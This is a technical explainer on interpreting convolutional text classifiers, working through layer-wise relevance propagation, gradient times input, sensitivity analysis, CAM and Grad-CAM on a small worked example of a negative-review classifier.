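# Explaining convolutional text classifiers with layer-wise relevance propagation, Grad-CAM and word clouds

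## How a convolutional network classifies a text

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of categories, such as positive and negative reviews, or pathology reports that do and do not concern a cancer. A convolutional neural network for text, or text CNN, scores every short run of consecutive words with a set of learned filters. It keeps the best match for each filter and adds these matches up into a score for each category. Researchers first developed convolutional networks for images, and *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014) described the version that became standard for text.

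A convolutional neural network (CNN) for text outputs a score but no explanation for it. To find out why a review counted as negative, one has to work back from the score to the words. Two families of methods do this for text CNNs. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the score back through the network one layer at a time. Grad-CAM, which comes from image recognition, uses gradients, the rates at which the score changes when something inside the network changes. Word clouds, which size each word by its score, can then combine the results from many texts. These methods all depend on the network's arithmetic, which is short enough to do by hand in the simplest text CNN.

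### From words to a class score

The network first replaces each word with a vector, which is a list of numbers. Kim used vectors of 300 numbers that an earlier language model had learned from 100 billion words of Google News. On sentences from movie reviews, the network reached 81.0% accuracy with these vectors, even though they stayed fixed during training, compared with 76.1% when its word vectors started out random. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to get similar vectors, which does not always suit the task. The nearest neighbour of "bad" was "good" in the Google News vectors, but it became "terrible" when Kim let the vectors change during training on review sentences.

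The network next scores the text's n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. It does this with filters, each of which is a set of weights for n-grams of one fixed length. With Kim's vectors, a filter for three-word n-grams has 900 weights, one for each number in the three vectors. To score an n-gram, the network multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the products. Many networks also add a constant, the bias. A text of 20 words contains 18 three-word n-grams, so each three-word filter produces 18 scores. Kim used 100 filters each for n-grams of three, four and five words.

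Two operations then reduce these scores to one number per filter. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces negative scores with zero. Max-pooling keeps only the filter's highest score anywhere in the text. The resulting number is called a feature, and Kim's network has 300 of them however long the text is. The order of the two operations doesn't change the feature, because a ReLU never lifts a lower score above a higher one. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016) applies the ReLU before max-pooling, while *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg, 2018) applies it afterwards.

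A linear layer turns the features into class scores. For each class it holds one output weight per feature, positive if the feature counts towards the class and negative if it counts against it. The class score is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its output weight. Finally, a function called softmax converts the class scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Without biases, the whole network fits in four lines:

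Fᵢⱼ = uᵢ · fⱼ

pⱼ = max(0, maxᵢ Fᵢⱼ)

sₖ = Σⱼ Wₖⱼ pⱼ

Pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σₘ exp(sₘ)

Here uᵢ is the i-th n-gram, with its word vectors joined end to end, and fⱼ is the j-th filter. Fᵢⱼ is that n-gram's score under that filter, pⱼ is feature j, Wₖⱼ is its output weight for class k, sₖ is the class score and Pₖ is the class probability.

Training adjusts the filters and the output weights together until the predictions fit a collection of labelled texts. Nobody chooses which phrases a filter responds to, so people can only find that out after training.

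Many later networks are slightly deeper than Kim's. The network in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019) has 150 filters and a hidden layer of 150 units between the features and the class scores. With a single linear layer, a feature's contribution to a class score is its value times its output weight. With a hidden layer of ReLUs, the contribution can't be calculated this way, because the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others.

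### Slot scores and winning n-grams

The score that a filter gives an n-gram is exactly the sum of the scores it gives each word. A two-word filter has one group of weights for the first position and another for the second. Jacovi and colleagues call these positions slots. A word's slot score is the dot product of its vector and the weights of its slot, so the same word can score high in one slot and low in another.

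Jacovi and colleagues report slot scores from a network they trained on reviews of electronic products. One of its three-word filters gave "is surprisingly good" a score of 9.42, the sum of 2.3 for "is", 4.32 for "surprisingly" and 2.8 for "good". The same filter gave "is not good" a score of 1.7, because "is" and "good" kept their slot scores but "not" scored −3.4 in the middle slot. A bias would not change the ranking of the two phrases, since a filter adds the same bias to every n-gram.

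Max-pooling then keeps only each filter's highest score. As Jacovi and colleagues point out, n-grams that don't produce the highest score for any filter have no influence on the decision. A text of 500 words contains 499 two-word n-grams, but a network with ten two-word filters uses at most ten of them, and often fewer, because several filters can score the same one highest. The position of the highest-scoring n-gram makes no difference, and neither does a second occurrence of it. Max-pooling also returns a score even when the text contains no good match. In a very positive review, a filter that normally responds to complaints still passes on its highest score, provided that score is above zero.

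### A worked example

In this example, a network with three two-word filters, no biases, and a single class, "negative review", classifies the text "service was not good". The network chooses that class when the class's score is above 0. The text contains three two-word n-grams. Each sum in the table shows the first word's slot score, then the second's.

| Filter | "service was" | "was not" | "not good" | Feature | Output weight | Feature × weight |
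|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 | −0.5 + 2.5 = 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| B | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 | 2.0 + 1.0 = 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| C | 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 | 0 + 0.1 = 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

The last column adds up to a class score of 2.2, which is above the threshold of 0, so the network classifies the review as negative. With only one class score, using this threshold is equivalent to using a softmax over two classes in which the other class always scores 0. The softmax gives the negative class a probability of about 0.90.

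Filters A and B both pick the n-gram "not good", but they have opposite effects on the score for a negative review. Filter A responds mainly to "good" in the second slot, and its negative output weight lowers the score. Filter B responds to both words, more strongly to "not", and raises the score. Filter C picks "service was", which is little evidence of whether the customer was happy, but it still adds 0.2 to the score. No filter picks "was not".

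The slot scores also determine how the class score changes when a word is removed. Without "not", the text reads "service was good" and contains a new n-gram, "was good". Filter A gives it 0.2 + 2.5 = 2.7 and filter B gives it 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1, while filter C's highest score is still 0.8, for "service was". The class score drops to −1.35 + 1.1 + 0.2 = −0.05, just below the threshold, so the network no longer classifies the review as negative. Removing "service" instead has a much smaller effect. Filter C's highest score becomes 0.3, for "was not", and the class score goes from 2.2 to 2.075. The drop of 0.125 is less than the 0.2 that "service was" had contributed, because "was not" now contributes 0.075 through filter C.

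### Where text CNNs are still in use

Kim's network improved on the best earlier results on four of seven tasks in 2014. Language processing has since moved to transformers, networks in which the representation of each word can draw on all the other words in the text. Large language models are transformers, and so are the smaller "encoders" that developers train further for a single task. *Toward Automating the Selection of Articles Reporting EQ-5D Data*, a paper on screening medical literature, describes transformers as the usual choice for recent text classification. The main competition for a text CNN may be encoders rather than large language models. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compared trained encoders with prompts to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are no longer the newest large language models, on four benchmarks with fixed labels. The encoders did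 as well or better, and they were faster and cheaper. Much current research treats Kim's network as a simple baseline. For example, *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026), a paper on small safety classifiers for ordinary processors, calls it a "cheap shallow baseline".

Convolutional classifiers are more than a baseline in cancer registries, which have to find patients with cancer among very large numbers of pathology reports. Toh, Kongkamol and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Application of Deep Learning Models for Case Finding*, trained five kinds of network on reports from a hospital in southern Thailand that produced 675,933 of them between 2005 and 2023. The CNN came first or close to first in most comparisons. When given all of a patient's reports as one text, it ranked a patient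 with cancer above one without in about 98 of 100 random pairs. Toh and colleagues add that a system run by the US National Cancer Institute and the Department of Energy uses CNNs, alongside another type of network, across 19 American registries. They did not test pretrained transformers, partly because of the computing power these need, so their results do not show that a CNN is the most accurate option.

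*Development of an Effective Federated Learning-Based Defense System Against Phishing Attacks* (Dogan, Buyuktanir and colleagues, 2026) describes a small CNN built into a browser for Android phones to detect phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. The CNN has 128 filters, each five words wide, and reads up to 500 words of a page's source code without sending the page anywhere. Its accuracy was 86%, and it missed about one phishing page in five. Dogan and colleagues acknowledge that higher accuracy has been reported for some systems trained on centrally collected data, but they accept the gap in return for privacy and speed.

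In the Thai study, Toh and colleagues manually reviewed 100 cases in which their best CNN and the registry disagreed. Of these, 41 were false positives, mostly benign reports that contained cancer vocabulary or ambiguous wording. The reviewers concluded that the networks relied heavily on cancer-related terms. A method that showed which words produced each score could have revealed the same problem with less reading.

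### What counts as an explanation

A local explanation accounts for one prediction, and a global explanation accounts for the model as a whole. In the worked example, a local explanation might be that "not good" supplied most of the score. A global explanation might be that filter B responds to "not" followed by a word like "good" and counts towards a negative review.

Local explanations of text classifiers usually consist of relevance scores. Relevance is the signed share of a score that a method assigns to a word or feature, positive if it supports the class and negative if it counts against it. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni call the text fragments on the two sides evidence and counter-evidence. Arras and colleagues use LRP to divide up the class score before softmax, which keeps the explanation of one class separate from the others. A probability can rise merely because another class's score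 has fallen. In the example, the quantity to explain is therefore the score of 2.2, not the probability of 0.90.

How good such an explanation is depends on its purpose. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities that researchers often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reached its prediction, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. In the example, an explanation that highlighted only "not good" would be very plausible but slightly unfaithful, because it would omit the 0.2 that came from "service was". Including "service was" would reflect the model's calculation more accurately but would probably seem odd to most readers.

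The difference is small here, but it can matter a great deal. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but wrong, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies the model, so someone will always find an input on which the explanation and the model disagree. It is more useful to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model and task.

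In a network with three filters, a person can check an explanation against the full calculation. With hundreds of filters and a hidden layer, the full calculation is still available but hard to interpret, so researchers use indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes these tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions, may capture different aspects of faithfulness, and can lead to different conclusions depending on the task or model.

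## Tracing a prediction back to words with layer-wise relevance propagation

In a text CNN, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the class score back to the features, then from each feature to the n-gram its filter picked, and from that n-gram to its words. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* to show which pixels of an image contribute to a classifier's decision. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) first applied it to text in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, using a CNN with 800 two-word filters that sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics.

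The principle behind LRP is conservation, which means that the relevance in every layer adds up to the class score:

class score = Σ relevance of features = Σ relevance of n-grams = Σ relevance of words

Conservation gives each number a scale. If the class score is 2.2, a word with a relevance of 1.1 accounts for half of it.

Conservation alone does not make an explanation meaningful. Bach and colleagues give the counterexample of a method that divides the score in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. In the worked example, the features of filters A, B and C contribute −1.0, 3.0 and 0.2. The absolute sizes add up to 4.2, so filter A would receive 1.0/4.2 of the class score, or 0.52. The three shares would add up to 2.2 as required, but filter A would appear to support the class "negative review" when it lowers the score. A useful rule also has to keep the sign of each contribution.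 Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints, not a single algorithm, so several rules go by the name.

### The rule for each layer

The basic rule gives each input of a unit a share of the unit's relevance in proportion to what the input contributed. Suppose that unit t receives the value aₘ from input m through a connection with weight wₘₜ. The input contributes aₘwₘₜ, and the unit's total zₜ is the sum of all such contributions plus the bias. The input's relevance is then

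Rₘ = Σₜ aₘwₘₜ / (zₜ + ε · sign(zₜ)) · Rₜ

The sum runs over all the units the input feeds into. The small constant ε, called the stabiliser, keeps the denominator away from zero. It also absorbs a little relevance, so with ε = 0.01 the features in the worked example would receive 2.19 in total instead of 2.2.

In a text CNN, LRP starts by setting the relevance of the chosen class to its class score and the relevance of all other classes to zero. The basic rule then divides the class score among the features. If ε is negligible and there is no bias, feature j simply receives its value times its output weight:

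Rⱼ = Wₖⱼ pⱼ / sₖ · sₖ = Wₖⱼ pⱼ

At max-pooling, all of the feature's relevance goes to the n-gram that activated the filter most strongly. The ReLU passes relevance on unchanged, since it has one input and one output.

The filter is another weighted sum, so the basic rule applies again. Let x be one number in the vectors of the winning n-gram, f its weight in filter j, and F the n-gram's score. Then

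R(x) = x · f / (F + ε · sign(F)) · Rⱼ

The preprint of *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* by Arras and colleagues omits the last factor, Rⱼ, which the journal version includes. Without it, every filter would distribute a total relevance of 1, regardless of how much it mattered to the class.

This step produces one relevance for each number in a word's vector, which is 300 per word with Kim's vectors. Adding them up gives the word's relevance. The numbers x · f for one word add up to its slot score, so the word's share from a filter is

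slot score / n-gram score × relevance of the feature

A word's relevance is the sum of its shares from all the filters that selected an n-gram containing it. A word in none of the selected n-grams has a relevance of zero. The same word can have different relevances in different places in a text. In newsgroup posts, Arras and colleagues found that the text CNN's relevance was concentrated on relatively few words, which they attribute to max-pooling.

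### LRP on the worked example

For the text "service was not good", LRP gives the following results. Each row shows how one filter's relevance reaches the words.

| Filter | Relevance of feature | "service" | "was" | "not" | "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −1.25 |
| B | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2.2 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 2.25 | −0.25 |

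Filter A gave "not good" a score of 2.0, of which −0.5 came from "not" and 2.5 from "good". The filter's relevance is −1.0, so "good" receives 2.5/2.0 of −1.0, which is −1.25, and "not" receives −0.5/2.0 of −1.0, which is 0.25. The word "not" supports the class because it lowers the score of a filter that counts against the class.

The word "good" counts slightly against a negative review because it has two opposite effects. It adds 1.0 through filter B, which responds to "not good", and subtracts 1.25 through filter A, which responds to "good" almost regardless of the word before it. The total of −0.25 makes the word look unimportant, although each effect is larger than anything "service" or "was" contributes.

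LRP divides up the score that the network calculated, with every filter's pick held fixed, but removing a word also changes the picks. A relevance of −0.25 therefore does not mean that the score would rise by 0.25 without the word. If "good" is removed, the text reads "service was not", and the filters pick again from the two remaining n-grams. Filter A now picks "service was" with 0.4, filter B picks "was not" with 0.5, and filter C keeps its 0.8. The class score becomes −0.2 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.5, a drop of 1.7.

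### Why LRP equals gradient times input

For a text CNN with ReLUs, a much simpler calculation called gradient times input gives the same result as LRP. It multiplies each number in the word vectors by its gradient, the rate at which the class score changes with that number. Each number x in the vector for "not" affects the class score through filters A and B, so its gradient is −0.5 times its weight in filter A plus 1.0 times its weight in filter B. Multiplying each gradient by its x and summing over the vector replaces each filter's weights with the word's slot score for that filter, which gives −0.5 × (−0.5) + 1.0 × 2.0 = 2.25, as in the table.

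The proof works backwards from the output. It assumes that ε is vanishingly small and that the biases keep their share of the relevance.

1. At the output, the relevance is the class score. The gradient of the class score with respect to itself is 1, so relevance equals gradient times value.
2. Suppose that this also holds for every unit t in some layer, so that Rₜ = aₜ · ∂s/∂aₜ. If the unit's ReLU is active, its output aₜ equals its total zₜ, and therefore Rₜ/zₜ = ∂s/∂aₜ.
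3. The basic rule then gives each input Rₘ = aₘ Σₜ wₘₜ · ∂s/∂aₜ. By the chain rule, the sum is the gradient of the class score with respect to aₘ, so relevance equals gradient times value one layer further down.
4. If a ReLU is inactive, the unit's output is zero and so is its relevance. No gradient passes through it either. At max-pooling, both the gradient and the relevance go only to the n-gram that the filter picked.

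Repeating steps 2 to 4 extends the result to the word vectors. The argument holds for any number of hidden layers, so it also applies to text CNNs in which a feature's contribution cannot be computed as its value times one output weight.

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) contains an early version of this proof. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues extended it to other activation functions in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). LRP replaces the slope of the activation function, used in the ordinary gradient, with the function's output divided by its input. For a ReLU the two are the same. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function, outputs 0.5 when its input is 0, so the ratio grows without limit as the input approaches zero. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP did not produce meaningful results in networks with sigmoids.

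The proof also shows that the stabiliser hardly matters in a ReLU network. Bach and colleagues introduced it because a fraction with a tiny denominator can become arbitrarily large. But when propagation through a ReLU network starts from the class score, a unit with a tiny total also has a tiny relevance, and the two cancel. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that gradient times input involves no division and so needs no stabiliser.

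Because of this equivalence, layer-wise relevance propagation shares a weakness of gradient times input. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), which describes a rival method called DeepLIFT, notes that gradient times input overlooks inputs whose effect has levelled off. In a text CNN, an n-gram that scores just below a filter's highest-scoring n-gram receives no relevance from that filter, although it would take over if the top one were removed.

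### Where the biases go

The worked example has no biases, but most real networks do. With the basic rule, the bias is part of a unit's total and is assigned a share of the relevance, so the words' relevances add up to the class score minus the biases' shares. In both of their early papers on text, Arras and colleagues instead spread each bias evenly over the unit's inputs. They spread the stabiliser the same way, so that the words' relevances add up to the full class score.

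This choice can change what an explanation shows. Suppose filter B had a bias of 1.0. Its score for "not good" would rise from 3.0 to 4.0, and the class score from 2.2 to 3.2. If the extra 1.0 is assigned to the bias, the words' relevances don't change. If it is spread over the words, "not" and "good" each receive an extra 0.5. The relevance of "good" then changes from −0.25 to 0.25, so the word appears to support the class.

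The extra 0.5 does not come from the word "good", because filter B adds the same bias to every n-gram. Spreading also gives every feature a share of the output layer's bias, even features whose value is zero. Keeping the bias separate therefore describes the words' contributions more accurately, although the total then needs an extra entry for the biases. It is also the only version that equals gradient times input.

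### Sensitivity analysis loses the sign

Arras and colleagues compared LRP with an older method, sensitivity analysis, which uses the square of the gradient. The difference is easiest to see for the three features in the worked example, where the gradients are the output weights:

| Filter | Gradient | Squared gradient | Gradient × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | 0.25 | −1.0 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
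| C | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.2 |

The squares are never negative, so filter A appears four times as important as filter C, with no indication that it works against the class. The squares add up to 1.3125, which isn't directly related to the class score of 2.2. They also don't depend on how strongly each filter responded to the text. If filter C's feature were 8 instead of 0.8, its squared gradient would still be 0.0625. For a word, sensitivity analysis sums the squared gradients of all the numbers in the word's vector.

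Arras and colleagues compared LRP with sensitivity analysis on a newsgroup post about space. When they asked for evidence about a topic other than motorcycles, LRP gave the word "ride" a strongly negative relevance, whereas sensitivity analysis highlighted it weakly, as though it were relevant to that topic. LRP also did better in tests that deleted words in order of relevance.

Sensitivity analysis finds the words whose vectors would alter the score most if changed slightly. This can be useful for studying how stable a prediction is, but a word in a real text cannot change slightly. To understand why a classifier labelled a review negative, a person needs to know how much each word contributed to the score, which layer-wise relevance propagation estimates.

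### Class score or probability

LRP can start from the class score, as in Arras and colleagues' work, or from the probability that the softmax computes from it. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, which applies LRP to how people walk, also removes the softmax and starts from the score.

Starting LRP from a probability instead of a class score can produce badly wrong relevance values. The text "service was good" has feature contributions of −1.35, 1.1 and 0.2 for the negative class. They add up to a class score of −0.05, which gives a probability of 0.4875. From the class score, LRP returns the three contributions unchanged. From the probability, it divides each contribution by −0.05 and multiplies it by 0.4875, which gives about 13.2, −10.7 and −1.95. These values add up to the probability apart from rounding, but all three signs are wrong and two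 of the values are more than 20 times as large as the probability in magnitude.

Gradient times input behaves differently, because the chain rule takes the softmax into account. In the worked example, this multiplies every relevance by P(1 − P), where P is the probability. The factor is always positive, so the signs and ranking of the words stay the same. For "service was not good", with a probability of about 0.90, the factor is about 0.09 and the relevance of "not" drops from 2.25 to 0.20. The more certain the network is, the smaller all the relevances become. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) tested gradient methods with both starting points in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*.

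The choice matters most when a network has a separate score for each of two classes. Softmax depends only on the difference between the two scores, so explaining just one of them leaves out half of the evidence. Suppose the worked example had a second class, "positive review", for which filter C had an output weight of 0.5. The n-gram "service was" would add 0.2 to the negative score and 0.4 to the positive score. An explanation of the negative score alone would list the n-gram as evidence for a negative review, even though it makes a positive prediction more likely.

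Explaining the difference between the two class scores solves this problem. The n-gram "service was" would then receive 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2. The 2025 paper by Arras and colleagues uses this approach for language models that choose between a singular and a plural verb. With two classes, the gradient of the probability is proportional to the gradient of the difference, so gradient times input computed on the probability also accounts for both classes.

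*Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets* (Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze, 2020) scores an n-gram for a class by subtracting its average relevance for the other classes from its relevance for that class. The method works for any number of classes. In one example, the network classified the review "great pocket pc phone combination" as positive. The word "great" had a slightly higher relevance for the positive class (0.082) than "great pocket pc" (0.079). But the longer phrase counted more strongly against the negative class, so it had the higher score after the subtraction (0.192 versus 0.179).

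### The LRP-A rule and the problem of signs

Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze also object to the basic rule. They consider a unit whose four inputs contribute −3, 2, 1 and −1, for a total of −1. Dividing each contribution by the total gives 3, −2, −1 and 1, so the input that lowers the total most appears to support it most. Their alternative, LRP-A, divides each contribution by the sum of the absolute contributions, here 7. This gives −0.43, 0.29, 0.14 and −0.14, which have the right signs.

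The objection leaves out the second half of the basic rule, which multiplies these ratios by the unit's relevance. If the unit is the class score, its relevance is −1, and the products are −3, 2, 1 and −1, the same as the original contributions. Bach and colleagues had already described this change of sign as a property of the rule. Hidden layers with ReLUs don't cause a problem either, because a unit with a negative total outputs zero and has no relevance to pass on.

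The signs come out wrong if LRP starts from a probability, which is positive even when the class score is negative. A predicted class can have a negative score if the other classes score lower. Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze's equations start from the network's output after the final activation function, which for a softmax is a probability. Their objection is therefore right for that starting point, but it is not a reason to abandon the basic rule when LRP can start from the class score instead.

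Their evidence for LRP-A is a comparison on one sentence, "any grandmother can make a roasted chicken better than this one", which their network wrongly classified as positive. Their reference was LIME, which makes many altered copies of a text and fits a simple model to the network's outputs. LRP-A gave nearly the same pattern as LIME, while the basic rule gave some words the opposite sign. A negative score for one of the classes, combined with a positive starting value, could cause these sign reversals.

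LRP-A also does not conserve relevance. In the worked example, it assigns −0.52 to filter A, 1.57 to filter B and 0.10 to filter C, a total of 1.15 instead of 2.2. The ranking stays the same because the rule divides all three contributions by 4.2. With a hidden layer, the ranking can change, because relevance shrinks most in units whose inputs make contributions of opposite sign. If LRP-A starts from a negative class score, its own signs are wrong.

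### Sufficient and necessary features

A list of relevances can be long, and many of the entries make no difference to the decision. Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze use LRP to find the few that do. They define two kinds of key feature among those that support the predicted class:

- A sufficient set keeps the prediction the same when all the other supporting features are set to zero and all the opposing features remain.
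- A necessary feature changes the prediction when it alone is set to zero.

In the worked example, filters B and C support the class and filter A opposes it. With C set to zero, the class score is −1.0 + 3.0 = 2.0, so B is sufficient. With B set to zero, the score is −1.0 + 0.2 = −0.8 and the network no longer classifies the review as negative, so B is also necessary. The same two results show that C is neither sufficient nor necessary.

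To find a small sufficient set of features, Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze sort the supporting features by relevance and set them to zero one at a time, starting with the weakest, until the prediction changes. LRP provides the order, but the network's output determines which features the prediction needs, so the result partly tests the explanation. The method assumes that setting a feature to zero is a sensible way to remove it, although in a real text max-pooling would rarely produce a zero if another n-gram could replace the one with the highest activation.

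Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze apply their definitions to n-grams instead of single filters, and they set every filter that picked an n-gram to zero together, which can change the outcome. In the worked example, filters A and B both picked "not good". Setting both to zero leaves a score of 0.2 from "service was", which is still above the threshold. By this definition, "not good" is not necessary, and "service was" is sufficient on its own. This happens because zeroing both filters removes the evidence against the class along with the evidence for it, although the definition of a sufficient set was supposed to keep the opposing evidence in place. Working with single filters avoids this problem but is harder to present to a reader, who sees only phrases.

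The method can still expose errors. One of Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze's networks, trained on 2,250 sentences, classified "Not frightening in the least and very realistic" as negative, and "not" was a necessary feature. When they removed the word, the prediction changed to positive, and "very realistic" was both sufficient and necessary. The network also classified "Not bad and very comprehensible" as negative. It had apparently learned to treat "not" as negative whatever came after it. They suggest adding training sentences that use the word in other ways.

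Some predictions have no necessary feature. For example, the network correctly classified "How tall is the building?" as a question that asks for a number, and "how tall" was sufficient but not necessary for that prediction. This happens when other evidence is enough to produce the same prediction.

### Other rules

Two other families of rules treat positive and negative contributions differently. The alpha-beta rule of Bach and colleagues divides one part of a unit's relevance, α, among the inputs with positive contributions and another part, β, among those with negative contributions:

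Rₘ = Σₜ (α · zₘₜ⁺ / zₜ⁺ + β · zₘₜ⁻ / zₜ⁻) · Rₜ

Here zₘₜ is the contribution aₘwₘₜ, the signs ⁺ and ⁻ mark the positive and negative contributions, and zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are their totals. The factors α and β add up to 1. With α = 1 and β = 0, the rule ignores negative contributions. The gamma rule keeps them but adds γ times each positive contribution before dividing up the relevance. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) notes that the gamma rule approaches the rule with β = 0 as γ grows.

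For the three features in the worked example, the rules give these relevances:

| Rule | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule, ε near 0 | −1.0 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | −0.407 | 2.444 | 0.163 | 2.2 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 0 | 2.062 | 0.138 | 2.2 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = −1 | −2.2 | 4.125 | 0.275 | 2.2 |
| LRP-A | −0.524 | 1.571 | 0.105 | 1.152 |

All of these rules except LRP-A conserve relevance, but the relevance they assign to filter A ranges from 0 to −2.2. With α = 1 and β = 0 in both the output layer and the filters, "good" receives about 0.69 and appears to be clear evidence for a negative review, because these settings discard the counter-evidence from filter A. Such an explanation can't show that the network had evidence for both classes.

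The rules that limit negative contributions come mainly from work on images, where they make explanations less noisy. Image researchers often combine rules. For example, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses the basic rule in the final layer and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. For text, the 2025 paper by Arras and colleagues describes the basic rule as the one that has worked well, and some of the other rules have failed later tests. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) recommends that users justify the rule they choose for each layer. For a text CNN, the basic rule also has the advantage of reproducing the network's own sums.

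### Extending LRP to transformers

Transformers contain operations that the basic rule does not cover. In an attention layer, the network calculates weights that determine how much each word draws on the others, and multiplies these weights by vectors that represent the words. Both factors depend on the text, so it isn't obvious how to divide the relevance of their product. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) treats the attention weights as constants, so all the relevance goes to the word vectors. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) gives half to each factor, whereas plain gradient times input would credit each factor with the whole product and so count it twice. AttnLRP then passes the attention weights' half back through the softmax that produced them. The softmax absorbs some of this relevance, much as a bias does, because its outputs are positive even when all its inputs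 are zero. Arras and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches and found that AttnLRP located the subject of a verb better in BERT and Llama 3 models. The older approach did better in GPT-2 models, and they could not explain the difference.

More recent work has tried to fill the remaining gaps. *Revisiting LRP* adds relevance for the signals that encode each word's position in a transformer, which earlier versions had left out. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) runs LRP on the record of operations that software already keeps for calculating gradients, so it isn't tied to one network design. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies LRP to models that process images as well as text, and *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) still compares its method with AttnLRP, among other methods. These additions don't affect text CNNs, because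 the original rules already cover their weighted sums, ReLUs and max-pooling.

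## Class activation maps and Grad-CAM on text

Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM show how much each position in the last convolutional layer contributed to a class score, whereas LRP traces the score all the way back to the word vectors. The result is a coarse heatmap laid over the picture for an image classifier, and a row of numbers, one for each position in the text, for a text classifier.

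### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping (CAM) for networks that end in average pooling and a single linear layer. Average pooling replaces a filter's scores with their mean. The scores of one filter at every position, after the ReLU, make up its feature map. If Aᵢⱼ is the value of map j at position i and the text has T positions, the class score without biases is

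sₖ = Σⱼ Wₖⱼ · (1/T) Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ

The order of the two sums makes no difference. Adding over the filters first gives one number per position, and these numbers form the class activation map:

Mₖ(i) = Σⱼ Wₖⱼ Aᵢⱼ

The average of the map is exactly the class score. Each position's value is therefore its contribution to the score, multiplied by T.

The network in the worked example also works here if average pooling replaces max-pooling. Each row below shows one filter's map for "service was not good", multiplied by the filter's output weight. The ReLU changed filter A's score of −0.2 for "was not" to zero.

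| | "service was" | "was not" | "not good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A × −0.5 | −0.2 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Filter B × 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Filter C × 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.075 | 0.025 |
| Class activation map | 0 | 0.575 | 2.025 |

The map's values add up to 2.6, and dividing by three gives the new class score of about 0.87. With average pooling, "was not" contributes to the score, although max-pooling did not select it for any filter.

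Zhou and colleagues preferred average pooling because it rewards a network for finding every part of an object, while with max-pooling the network needs to find only the most distinctive part. They tested both on photographs, using otherwise identical networks. Both classified about equally well, but average pooling located objects slightly better, with a localization error of 43.0% compared to 45.3% for max-pooling.

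### Grad-CAM

CAM requires a single linear layer after the pooling, so a network with other layers there has to be rebuilt and retrained first. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed this restriction by using gradients in place of the output weights:

αₖⱼ = (1/T) Σᵢ ∂sₖ/∂Aᵢⱼ

Lₖ(i) = max(0, Σⱼ αₖⱼ Aᵢⱼ)

The first line averages the gradient of the class score over all positions in map j to get the map's weight. The second line adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero. In a network that meets CAM's requirements, every gradient in map j equals Wₖⱼ/T, so Grad-CAM produces the class activation map divided by T, with negative values set to zero. Software usually rescales heatmaps to run from 0 to 1, which removes the effect of the division.

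Selvaraju and colleagues set negative values in their maps to zero because regions with those values probably belong to other categories. Without this step, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the target object. This reasoning fits a photograph with a cat on one side and a dog on the other better than it fits text, where a single phrase such as "not good" can hold evidence for and against a class.

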